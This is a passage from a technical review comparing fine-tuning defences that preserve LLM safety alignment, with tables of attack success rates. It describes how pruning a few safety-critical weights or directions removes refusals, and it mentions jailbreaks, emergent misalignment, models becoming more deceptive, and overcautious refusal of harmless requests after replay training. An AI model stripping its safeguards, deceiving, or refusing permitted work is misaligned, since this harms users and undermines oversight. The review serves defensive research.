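so the layer's output on those prompts stays the same whatever $A$ and $B$ become. If the harmful inputs all point along the first axis, for example, then

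$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}P=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The update keeps its second column, which affects only other kinds of input. When every adapter has such a projector, the protection extends through the network, because each layer passes unchanged outputs to the next.

The protection is only approximate in practice. A few hundred prompts contain thousands of tokens, probably enough to span all 4,096 input dimensions of an attention matrix in Llama-2. The exact null space would then contain only the zero vector and the adapter could learn nothing, so the code must treat small eigenvalues as zero. The guarantee also covers only the tokens of the sampled prompts, so it preserves the start of a refusal better than later tokens, whose inputs depend on the answer written so far.

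GuardSpace also changes the adapters' starting weights. It splits each weight matrix into components, ranks them by how much they matter on harmful prompts, freezes the important ones, and initializes the adapter from the 128 least important. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on GSM8K with 10% harmful data.

| Method | ASR | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.4% | 13.8% |
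| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 36.0% | 23.6% |
| AsFT | 14.4% | 26.0% |
| GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% |
| GuardSpace without the projector | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| GuardSpace without the special start | 5.2% | 26.2% |

Nearly all of GuardSpace's safety comes from the projector. Splitting the weights, which would be the most direct use of a safety subspace, contributes little to safety and slightly more to accuracy. The ASR was 24.8% when the projector was built from 120 harmful prompts, and it fell to between 4% and 6% with more than about 220. The comparison with AsFT is not quite even, because the baseline scores are identical to those in the AsFT paper, where the adapters had rank 8, while GuardSpace used rank 128.

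Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that no constraint on the weights alone can be enough. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. If fine-tuning changes both, the output before the layer's nonlinear step changes by roughly

$$W_0\,\Delta h+\Delta W\,h_0.$$

Limiting $\Delta W$ keeps the second term small but doesn't directly limit the first. For a given prompt, though, $\Delta h$ comes only from weight changes in earlier layers, so the argument holds when some weights are unconstrained or when small changes build up over many layers. It doesn't apply to an exact null-space constraint on every layer that training can change.

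CWAC combines a null-space projection of the gradients with a penalty on changes in activations. The penalty uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. During fine-tuning, CWAC runs harmful prompts through the model and penalizes changes in the safety-related features. This makes it partly an output penalty, since it compares the model's activations on those prompts with the aligned model's.

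Across three tasks on Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate was 66.03% with ordinary fine-tuning, 17.64% with AsFT and 9.77% with CWAC. CWAC's average accuracy was 87.78%, compared with 73.75% for AsFT. A version of CWAC with only the weight projection still beat most of the baselines, so much of the benefit came from the weight constraint. The accuracies are hard to compare with other groups' results, which vary widely even for the same model and task. On GSM8K with Llama-2-7B, Peng and colleagues report 72.56% and Zhang and colleagues report 28.0%.

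The protection weakened at higher learning rates. When Peng and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.0000001 to 0.0001, CWAC's attack success rate rose from 35% to 68%, and AsFT's from 47% to 82%. One possible reason is that projecting gradients keeps the updates in the subspace only under plain gradient descent. Optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, which can move the update out of the subspace unless the code projects it again afterward.

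### Rotating the weights before freezing some of them

A change of coordinates can fix EWC's trouble with directions that are spread over many weights. Recall the two weights with overlapping effects:

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns this into a diagonal matrix with entries 1.9 and 0.1. One new coordinate accounts for 95% of the sensitivity, so freezing it protects the old behaviour, while the other can change with little effect.

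Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, apply this idea to whole weight matrices. They collect a layer's input activations $H$ on harmful prompts paired with refusals, decompose $HH^\top=U\Sigma U^\top$, and rewrite the weights as $\widetilde W=WU$. Each column of $\widetilde W$ corresponds to one direction in the layer's input, and the first few columns correspond to the directions in which the safety examples' activations are largest. Their method, WSR-Tune, scores each entry of $\widetilde W$ by summing the absolute gradients of the safety loss, freezes the highest-scoring fraction in each layer, and trains the rest as usual.

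The useful baseline is to freeze the same kind of high-scoring parameters without rotating first. The group fine-tuned a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B on a new task and averaged its attack success rate (ASR) over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts reworked to get past refusals.

| Fine-tuning | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 53.84% |
| 10% of original weights frozen | 33.95% |
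| 30% of original weights frozen | 21.44% |
| 50% of original weights frozen | 18.43% |
| WSR-Tune, 10% of rotated coefficients frozen | 14.67% |

Freezing a tenth of the rotated coefficients protected the model better than freezing half of the original weights. Both versions freeze parameters according to their importance for safety and differ mainly in the rotation, so this is some of the clearest evidence that the choice of coordinates matters. It suggests that sensitivity to harmful prompts is concentrated in a fairly small set of directions that don't correspond to individual weights. Those directions may also matter for other tasks, since experiments in a later section suggest that safety and general ability overlap a good deal.

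WSR-Tune computes its rotation once, before fine-tuning, and keeps it fixed. Activations on harmful prompts will shift as the trainable coefficients change, so the frozen coefficients may gradually stop being the ones that matter most. As with Fisher values, recomputing the rotation during a long run would help only while the model still refuses.

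## Independent comparisons of weight constraints and output constraints

Few groups have tested a weight constraint and an output constraint on the same model and data. In those tests, the output constraint usually kept the model safer for the same loss of accuracy. But the methods also differed in which prompts they used, whether they trained on safety examples, and how well their settings suited the task. These differences explain much of the gap in safety.

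### EWC and output matching on harmless data

Alssum and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They gave the base version of Llama-2-7B safety training on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it with rank-8 LoRA on 5,000 GSM8K maths problems, 5,000 film reviews from SST-2, or 10,000 Python exercises. They averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over three sets of harmful requests, using Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard to classify the responses.

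Two of the other methods penalize squared differences from the aligned model. Learning without forgetting (LwF) compares last hidden states on the new task's own data, and dark experience replay (DER) compares logits on stored safety prompts. MagMax instead merges weights after training. For each weight, it keeps the larger of two changes from the base model, the one after safety training or the one after fine-tuning.

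| Method | Safety examples during fine-tuning | ASR after maths | Maths accuracy | ASR after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | No | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | No | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | No | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| LwF | No | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM (gradient projection) | Yes | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | Yes | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

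EWC did badly on both maths and code, but in different ways. On maths it prevented only about a third of the rise in ASR and lowered accuracy by one point, so the penalty looks too weak. On code it cut the ASR to 8.7%, but the EWC model solved 14 of the 164 test problems (8.5%), compared with 34 (20.7%) for the ordinary model.

Alssum and colleagues report no search over penalty strengths, so a larger $\lambda$ might have given EWC a good maths result. Tuning is less likely to explain the code result, where EWC had an ASR of 8.7% and a score of 8.5%, compared with 0.5% and 18.9% for DER. A weaker penalty shouldn't lower EWC's ASR, and a stronger one shouldn't raise its score, so EWC probably couldn't match DER at any strength. We'd expect this pattern if the diagonal Fisher values put much of the penalty on weights that matter for text in general and too little on weights that matter for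 refusals.

Differences of a point or two in maths accuracy mean little here. The score comes from 500 problems, which gives a standard error of about two points, and Alssum and colleagues don't report repeated runs. The differences in ASR are far too large to come from this kind of noise.

Neither LwF nor DER uses a KL divergence, so their success doesn't carry over directly to the output KL penalty. Suppose "Sorry" and "Sure" are the only likely tokens and the logit of "Sorry" falls by 1. The KL divergence (with the reference first) is 0.12 if the refusal had a probability of 50%, but only 0.0007 if it had a probability of 99.9%. The squared error between the logits, which DER uses, is 1 in both cases. DER therefore penalizes the first small changes to a confident refusal much more than a KL penalty would, which is an advantage when the aligned model refuses almost every harmful request.

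LwF used no harmful requests in this test, yet it reduced the ASR after maths training to 2.7%. This goes against the worry that an anchor on maths prompts cannot protect refusals. However, matching the last hidden state is a strict condition. If fine-tuning does not change the final output matrix, two models with the same last hidden state give every token the same probability, including tokens unrelated to maths. LwF also had the lowest maths accuracy in the table.

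### The same safety examples with two kinds of constraint

A-GEM and DER make a fairer pair because both stored the same number of safety examples, 250 for maths and film reviews and 500 for code. A-GEM constrains the weight updates. When the task gradient $g$ conflicts with the safety gradient $g_s$, it replaces $g$ with

$$g'=g-\frac{g^\top g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s.$$

On harmless data the two methods did about equally well. After all three tasks, both had an attack success rate below 2%, and A-GEM scored slightly better on the new tasks. With the same safety examples, it seems to matter little whether the constraint acts on weight updates or on outputs, at least when the new data are harmless.

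Alssum and colleagues then replaced 10% of the fine-tuning data with harmful requests and harmful answers, and the two methods came apart.

| Method | Safety examples during fine-tuning | ASR, maths | ASR, film reviews | ASR, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | No | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% |
| Safe LoRA | No | 24.4% | 72.4% | 35.5% |
| LwF | No | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | Yes | 5.8% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
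| A-GEM | Yes | 16.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% |
| Lisa | Yes | 1.8% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| DER | Yes | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% |

About 41% of batches of five contain at least one harmful example, so the task gradient often conflicts with safety. A-GEM then removes the conflicting part, which makes $g'^\top g_s=0$ and keeps the loss on the stored examples constant to first order. A step of size $\eta$ still changes that loss by about $\tfrac12\eta^2\,g'^\top H g'$, where $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. These changes can add up over 3,000 steps, and A-GEM doesn't pull the model back once it has drifted, whereas DER does because its penalty grows with the distance from the stored logits.

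Safety examples account for most of the gains. Mixing them into the maths data, with no other method, cut the ASR from 76.7% to 5.8%, which is 95% of the improvement that DER achieved. On this model, Lisa's proximal L2 penalty on the weights did about as well as DER's output penalty when both methods could train on refusals. Both also worked well with 50 stored examples instead of 250, with an ASR after maths training of 3.1% for Lisa and 3.5% for DER.

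The two methods differed more on other models. After GSM8K training, Mistral-7B had an ASR of 19.5% with Lisa and 7.1% with DER, and both methods reduced maths accuracy by less than two points. On Gemma-2B, Lisa had a lower ASR than DER (0.6% against 4.0%), but its accuracy fell to 21.0%, compared with 32.6% for DER and 30.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Using the same penalty strength for Lisa evidently doesn't suit all three models.

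Safe LoRA had no safety examples and barely lowered the ASR on film reviews, but it kept the highest maths accuracy of the defences, 23.0%. Both results suggest that it left many updates uncorrected. In earlier tests, Safe LoRA's results depended heavily on its threshold. Alssum and colleagues report no search for a good threshold, so their figures for this one setting may understate the method.

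The replay methods also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On harmless prompts that look dangerous, the refusal rate after poisoned maths training was 18.0% with Lisa, 14.4% with DER and 3.0% with LwF, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues suggest that training on extra safety data makes models oversensitive, but they don't give the rate for the safety-trained model before fine-tuning. If it already refused many harmless prompts, DER may have preserved that behaviour, as an output penalty should.

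LwF has the same three ASRs in the tests on harmless and poisoned data, and two of its three task scores also match, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other. Another table gives an ASR of 2.8% after training on harmless maths data, close to the 2.7% in the main table, so any error may not matter much for maths. We can't check the other two tasks.

LwF also failed abruptly when Alssum and colleagues raised the harmful share of the maths data from 10% to 20%. Its ASR jumped from 2.7% to 55.6%, while DER's rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%, and to 4.8% at 30%. LwF computes its penalty on the customer's data, so on each harmful example the penalty pulls the model toward the aligned model while the training loss pulls it toward the harmful answer. DER computes its penalty on refusals that the customer can't alter.

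### A test in which the KL penalty did almost nothing

Bach and colleagues compared a KL penalty with EWC, and EWC performed slightly better. They fine-tuned three chat models with rank-32 LoRA on four harmless datasets, one after another: general instructions, maths problems, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. The ASRs below are averages over the four stages and three random seeds.

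| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Random sample of the data | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Examples with mid-sized gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The KL penalty used no safety prompts. It had almost no effect on safety or on the task scores, which averaged 61.0%, 46.4% and 54.8%, against 59.1%, 46.5% and 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. It was probably too weak to tell us much about output penalties in general.

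EWC clearly helped only on Qwen2.5-7B. Its Fisher values seem to have come from the earlier tasks instead of from safety prompts, since Bach and colleagues describe the method as protecting task-critical parameters. They write that EWC made Llama-3.1-8B less safe, although the model's ASR in the table is four points lower with EWC than with ordinary fine-tuning. On HarmBench, a more varied set of attacks, its ASR was higher with EWC (31.0%) than with ordinary fine-tuning (27.8%) or the KL penalty (27.7%).

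O-LoRA, a weight constraint, beat both. It learns each new task in weight directions perpendicular to those that earlier tasks used, and it reduced the HarmBench ASR to 10.0%. Task accuracy fell by about three points on Qwen2.5-7B but rose on the other two models. O-LoRA doesn't try to identify directions that carry safety, and it has no earlier adapter to avoid during the first task, so it may have helped mainly by limiting how much each later task could add to the drift.

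Training on a random sample of the data made all three models safer than the KL penalty did, and two of them safer than EWC did. Most of the other comparisons lack this control. A constraint that slows learning should have to outperform training on less data.

The same group also fine-tuned models on three selections from the same general instruction data and measured the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and aligned models. On Qwen2.5-7B, divergences of 0.17, 0.23 and 0.25 corresponded to ASRs of 5.8%, 12.7% and 18.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, divergences of 0.06, 0.11 and 0.14 corresponded to ASRs of 4.9%, 9.8% and 15.1%. Within each model, the ASR rose with the divergence, which supports penalizing divergence. But Qwen had a much lower ASR at 0.17 than Llama had at 0.14, so a KL limit that suits one model may be too loose for another.

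### KL and Safe LoRA against emergent misalignment

After fine-tuning on subtly bad legal advice or insecure code, some models give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to prevent this while still letting the model learn the narrow task it is being trained on.

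They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-32 LoRA on 5,400 examples of subtly bad legal, medical or security advice, or insecure code. Their KL penalty compares the model with the original one on the same training data, so it uses no safety prompts. To measure broad misalignment, they asked the model eight open-ended questions, each in three formats, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They measured narrow misalignment on held-out questions from the training domain, where a high rate means the model learned the task.

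The August 2025 version of the paper also tested Safe LoRA. The version published at ICML 2026 leaves it out and covers only defences that act during training. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Method | Legal, broad | Legal, narrow | Medical, broad | Medical, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 25.29% | 22.73% | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| KL, $\lambda=0.03$ | 19.38% | 20.30% | 10.25% | 52.53% |
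| KL, $\lambda=0.1$ | 2.21% | 8.73% | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| Safe LoRA, threshold 0.3 | 19.67% | 9.57% | 5.83% | 33.13% |
| Safe LoRA, threshold 0.4 | 3.46% | 1.05% | 2.21% | 10.21% |
| Safe LoRA, threshold 0.5 | 2.71% | 0.73% | 0.92% | 3.48% |

On legal advice, Safe LoRA at a threshold of 0.3 did far worse than KL at 0.1 (19.67% against 2.21%). Part of that gap is due to tuning, because Safe LoRA's figure fell to 2.71% at a threshold of 0.5.

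KL still did better than Safe LoRA in the fairer comparison, between settings that left about the same broad misalignment. On legal advice, KL at 0.03 and Safe LoRA at 0.3 both left between 19% and 20%, but the KL model learned the narrow task about twice as well (20.30% against 9.57%). At the low end of broad misalignment, the narrow-task rate was 8.73% for KL at 0.1 and 0.73% for Safe LoRA at 0.5. On code, KL at 0.03 and Safe LoRA at 0.5 both left 0.54% broad misalignment, with narrow-task rates of 50.23% and 22.33%.

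This is the best evidence in these studies that an output penalty can beat a weight constraint for reasons other than tuning or safety examples. Neither method used safety prompts, and each had five candidate settings. However, Safe LoRA, unlike the output penalty, acts only after training, and each result comes from a single run.

LDIFS, which penalizes the squared distance between the trained and original models' activations at every fifth layer, failed in the same experiment. Broad misalignment on legal advice was 26.75% with it and 25.29% without. Kaczér and colleagues tried five penalty strengths from 0.01 to 1.0 and found almost no difference in safety or learning, which suggests that all five were too weak. LwF also matches internal vectors by squared error, and it worked well for Alssum and colleagues. A penalty's strength is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the quantity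 it multiplies.

The broad rates also come from only eight questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and compared the rate from these questions with scores for eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. The rate correlated well with the overall amount of change (rank correlation 0.84). But among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. Deception accounted for most of the largest disagreements. A model with a broad rate of 2% after KL training could therefore have become more deceptive without the eight questions showing it.

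### What a KL penalty can stop a model from learning

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the KL penalty blocks harmless learning. They trained the model to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the symbols for plus, minus, times and divide had swapped meanings. At three levels of difficulty, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30.0%, 34.3% and 37.7% correct. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, the model scored 48.2% with the KL penalty and 37.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.

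A small calculation shows why this is surprising. Suppose the training data always give token $a$ as the answer, and the reference model gives it probability $r$. With the reference first in the KL, the loss for a model that gives $a$ probability $q$ is

$$-\ln q+\lambda\Big[r\ln\frac{r}{q}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q}\Big],$$

and it is smallest at

$$q=\frac{1+\lambda r}{1+\lambda}.$$

When the reference model comes first in the KL divergence, the loss is lowest at a weighted average of the data and the reference model's distribution. Kaczér and colleagues used $\lambda=0.1$, so the trained model's probability for the new answer, $q$, should end up at about 0.91 even if the reference gave that answer almost no probability. When the trained model comes first, the new answer should still get more than half the probability unless the reference gave it less than about two chances in a billion.

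So the penalty as written shouldn't have blocked the task completely. Perhaps the code sums the KL over tokens but averages the ordinary loss, which would make the effective $\lambda$ much larger than the nominal one. With an effective $\lambda$ of 10, $q$ would be about 0.09 and the model would keep giving the old answer. The bad-advice results fit this explanation, because at a nominal $\lambda$ of 1 the model learned almost none of the narrow task. Or one pass through the data may have been too short for the model to overcome the penalty. Either way, the zeros are weaker evidence against KL penalties in general than they appear.

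The KL penalty did not reduce accuracy on a more realistic task, answering reading questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model answered none of the questions correctly before training, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. Kaczér and colleagues found the improvement again with other seeds. The original model was probably uncertain about Faroese text, and learning a new answer incurs a smaller penalty when it spreads its probability over many tokens than when it strongly favors a different answer.

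Adding data worked at least as well as KL here. Mixing in 5% of ordinary instruction examples cut broad misalignment on legal advice to 2.33%, while the narrow rate stayed at 21.20%. Kaczér and colleagues then chose non-refusal examples on which deliberately misaligned models had a much higher loss than the aligned model. Broad misalignment fell to 0.79%, with a narrow rate of 21.73%. The model trained with the chosen examples could still learn the swapped operators, but 15.0% of its answers to the same questions were incoherent, compared with 2.3% for KL and 22.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

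A KL penalty may also protect a model only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that KL regularization suppressed emergent misalignment but that the misalignment spread again after very little further training without the penalty. This makes sense if the penalty holds the model at a point where reducing the task loss would still move it toward the broadly misaligned solution. A developer who uses a KL penalty in one stage of training and drops it in the next would then lose much of its benefit.

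Soligo and colleagues also found that a model's weights need to change less for it to become broadly misaligned than for it to become misaligned only in the narrow domain. If so, a proximal L2 penalty would favour the broadly misaligned solution. For example, if the broad solution lies at distance 1 from the aligned weights and the narrow one at 1.5, the penalty on the narrow solution is 2.25 times as large, even though it behaves much more like the aligned model on everyday questions. A KL penalty on a wide range of prompts would instead be larger for the broad solution. In this case, output distance is in principle the better measure, however the penalties are tuned.

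### Penalties on a few tokens

An output penalty can also cover only part of the output. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, because a model that begins with "I cannot" will usually go on to refuse. Fine-tuning on answers that start differently can change those tokens quickly. One way to slow this is to multiply the training gradient for each token $y_t$ by

$$w_t=2\,\sigma\big(\beta_t[\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)-\ln\pi_\theta(y_t)]\big),$$

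where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the method protects position $t$. The weight starts at 1 and falls as the model gives the training token more probability than the reference did. Suppose the reference gave "Sure" a probability of 0.001 and training has raised it to 0.01. With $\beta_t=2$, which might suit the first few tokens, $w_t$ is 0.02, so the push toward "Sure" has almost stopped. With $\beta_t=0.1$, which might suit later tokens, $w_t$ is 0.89, and the model keeps learning nearly as fast as before.

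This approach needs no safety prompts, but how well it works depends on how the new task's answers begin. If a customer's data require every answer to begin a particular way, strongly protecting the first tokens will make that opening harder to learn.

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, penalize the squared change in the logit of a refusal word, such as "I" or "cannot", at every position in the training data. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca's ordinary instructions and used an automated classifier to judge the models' answers to harmful requests. The table shows the share of answers judged harmful at LoRA ranks 16 and 32.

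| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat, rank 16 | Llama-2-7B-Chat, rank 32 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rank 16 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 23.7% | 31.7% | 13.8% | 14.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 15.7% | 14.5% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Penalty on "I" | 2.9% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Penalty on "cannot" | 3.4% | 0.6% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

The penalty on a single word beat Safe LoRA in every column. It hardly affected learning: the loss on held-out Alpaca examples was 0.80 with the penalty and 0.79 without. Each training step took about a third longer than with ordinary LoRA. However, the developers tested their own method, and they used validation data to choose the penalty strength, with stronger penalties for riskier datasets. A company that doesn't know whether a customer's data are harmful would have to guess how strong to make the penalty.

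Training on 100 openly harmful examples was a harder test. Llama-2's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 62.3% with ordinary LoRA but stayed at 0% with a penalty on either word. Llama-3's rate rose from 12.7% to 47.3% with ordinary LoRA. The penalty on "I" held it at 13.5%, and a penalty on both words lowered it to 4.0%, below the original model's rate. A penalty that only preserves the original model's behaviour shouldn't make it safer, so some of the effect must come from something else. The penalty may have disturbed training in a way that happened to favour refusals.

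In principle, keeping one logit fixed doesn't preserve a refusal, because the other logits can still change. Suppose "I", which starts the refusal, has a logit of 3, "Sure" has a logit of 1, and no other token is likely. "I" then has a probability of 88%. Raising the logit of "Sure" to 5 cuts this to 12% without increasing the penalty on the logit of "I". In practice, all the logits are computed from the same last hidden state, so constraining one limits how that state can change and indirectly affects the others.

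Bach and Tran also penalized changes in the logits of randomly chosen words, and this too made Llama-2 safer. If penalizing changes to words unrelated to refusal helps, the penalty must work at least partly by limiting change in general, so the results are only weak evidence that refusals depend on particular words.

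## Experiments that try to locate safety in the weights

For a weight anchor to leave most of a network free to learn, refusals must depend on a fairly small part of the network that researchers can find. Some groups have looked for that part by deleting weights until the model stops refusing. Others have compared the directions in which safety training, harmful training and ordinary training move the weights. Safety looks easy to locate in the deletion experiments, but not in most of the comparisons.

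### Removing safety-critical weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, worked with the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-chat. They gave every weight two importance scores, one for refusals and one for ordinary answers. The refusals were Llama-2's own answers to 420 harmful requests, and the ordinary answers came from Alpaca with the safety-related examples filtered out. Their main score, SNIP, is

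$$I(W_{ij})=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|,$$

where $L$ is the loss on an answer. It estimates how much the loss would change if one set the weight to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1. (Wei and colleagues call each weight a "neuron", a word that usually means a unit with a whole row or column of weights.)

The weights that matter most for refusals also matter for the model's general ability. Removing the weights that scored highest destroyed the 7B model's safety, but it also lowered its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests from 58% to about 35%. Guessing would score about 37.5%, because three of the tests have two options and three mostly have four.

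To separate the two, Wei and colleagues took the top $q$ percent of weights for refusals and left out any that were also in the top $p$ percent for ordinary answers:

$$S(p,q)=S^{\text{safety}}(q)-S^{\text{utility}}(p).$$

Removing what remained, less than 3% of the weights, raised the attack success rate to nearly 100% on plain requests and on two kinds of attack, while accuracy stayed above 50%. But a fall in accuracy from 58% to 50% would remove about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

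Their version for directions was cleaner. They ran text through a layer, collected its outputs, and found the output directions that were most active in refusals and in ordinary answers. With $\Pi^s$ and $\Pi^u$ as the projectors onto these two sets, they subtracted

$$\Delta W=(I-\Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\,W$$

from the weights. The factor $\Pi^s$ picks out what the layer writes during refusals, and $I-\Pi^u$ deletes whatever ordinary answers also use heavily. In one setting they removed six safety directions out of 4,096 and protected the top 96 directions for ordinary answers. The ASR rose to 71% on plain requests and to 97% when the request ended in an adversarial suffix, a string of characters optimized to defeat refusals. Accuracy stayed at 58%.

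The top 5% of weights for safety and the top 5% for general ability overlapped less in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, than in the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

Looking for the parts of a model that predict harmfulness is a poor way to find the parts that produce refusals. For more than half of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads, a simple classifier could use the head's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the most predictive heads damaged safety less than removing the weights chosen by set difference, when both left the model with the same general accuracy.

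### Freezing the same weights

In the experiment most relevant to anchoring, Wei and colleagues froze the 7B model's top-scoring safety weights and fine-tuned the rest on a few Alpaca examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on plain harmful requests.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
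| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped only against the smallest dataset, and even then a model with two-thirds of its weights frozen answered almost a quarter of harmful requests. Wei and colleagues think fine-tuning creates alternative pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

The scoring method may also have contributed. Suppose a model chooses between "Sorry" and "Sure" by a score $z=s-c$, where safety training has raised the weight $s$ to 3 and left the weight $c$ at 0. The probability of "Sorry" is 95%. Setting $s$ to zero cuts it to 50%, so $s$ is safety-critical. Because $c$ is already zero, its SNIP score is zero and it would not be frozen. Fine-tuning can then raise $c$ to 5 while $s$ stays frozen, which lowers the probability of "Sorry" to 12%.

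SNIP measures the effect of deleting a weight, but an anchor requires an estimate of the effect of changing it. Fisher information is the better guide here because it gives $s$ and $c$ the same value, so EWC would penalize the rise in $c$. The freezing result is therefore weaker evidence against EWC than against freezing, although EWC has also failed, for example in the fine-tuning tests by Alssum's group.

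The test was also severe, since 100 examples were enough to raise the ASR to 94%. It covered only Llama-2-chat and counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked typical refusal phrases. In their work on WSR-Tune, Kim and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier research that freezing safety-critical neurons doesn't generally prevent later attacks. Yet in their own tests, freezing half of the original weights cut the ASR after fine-tuning by about two-thirds. So freezing can reduce the damage, but it takes a lot of frozen weights and doesn't reliably stop the damage.

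### Keeping or deleting the alignment directions

Safe LoRA and its relatives rely on the alignment matrix, which they treat as a guide to the directions that carry safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on two Llama and three Qwen2.5 models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix they took the top $k$ singular directions of the alignment matrix as the columns of $U_k$ and built two projectors:

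$$P_k=U_kU_k^\top,\qquad P_k^\perp=I-P_k.$$

$P_k$ keeps the part of an update that lies in the supposed safety subspace, and $P_k^\perp$ deletes it. The two controls are "Random-K", which picks $k$ singular directions of the alignment matrix at random instead of the strongest ones, and "Random", which takes its directions from a random matrix.

In the parallel-projection experiment, each chat model was fine-tuned on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. Only the part of each update that lay along the alignment directions was kept. If safety were located in those directions, harmful updates should have been unusually strong or unusually weak along them. Instead, the share of an update's squared size that remained was about the same for maths and harmful updates, with all three choices of directions.

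The effect on behaviour did depend on which directions were kept. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of them. It gives maths accuracy for the model trained on maths, and harmfulness, which GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5, for the model trained on harmful answers.

| Part of the update kept | Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmfulness | Llama-2-7B, maths | Llama-2-7B, harmfulness |
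|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chat model) | 47% | 1.55 | 20% | 1.74 |
| Top alignment directions | 53% | 1.80 | 24% | 2.34 |
| Random-K | 50% | 1.66 | 23% | 1.91 |
| Random | 50% | 1.65 | 23% | 1.91 |
| All | 61% | 2.09 | 30% | 3.41 |

On the Qwen model, the top alignment directions accounted for 43% of the gain in maths and 46% of the rise in harmfulness, while random directions accounted for about 20% of each. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions amplify whatever the model is learning, good or bad. This weakens the case for Safe LoRA, which assumes that the part of an update along the alignment matrix is safe.

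The symmetry was imperfect. On Llama-2, the top directions accounted for 36% of the rise in harmfulness and random directions for 10%, while for maths the figures were 40% and 30%. Harmful behaviour may be more concentrated in the top directions than maths is, but the maths scores are too coarse to be sure.

The second experiment was closer to what a company might face. Ponkshe and colleagues mixed 20% harmful examples into the maths data, then deleted the top alignment directions from the resulting update to see whether this would reduce harmfulness without reducing maths accuracy. Both fell together. Deleting the alignment directions reduced accuracy faster than deleting random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

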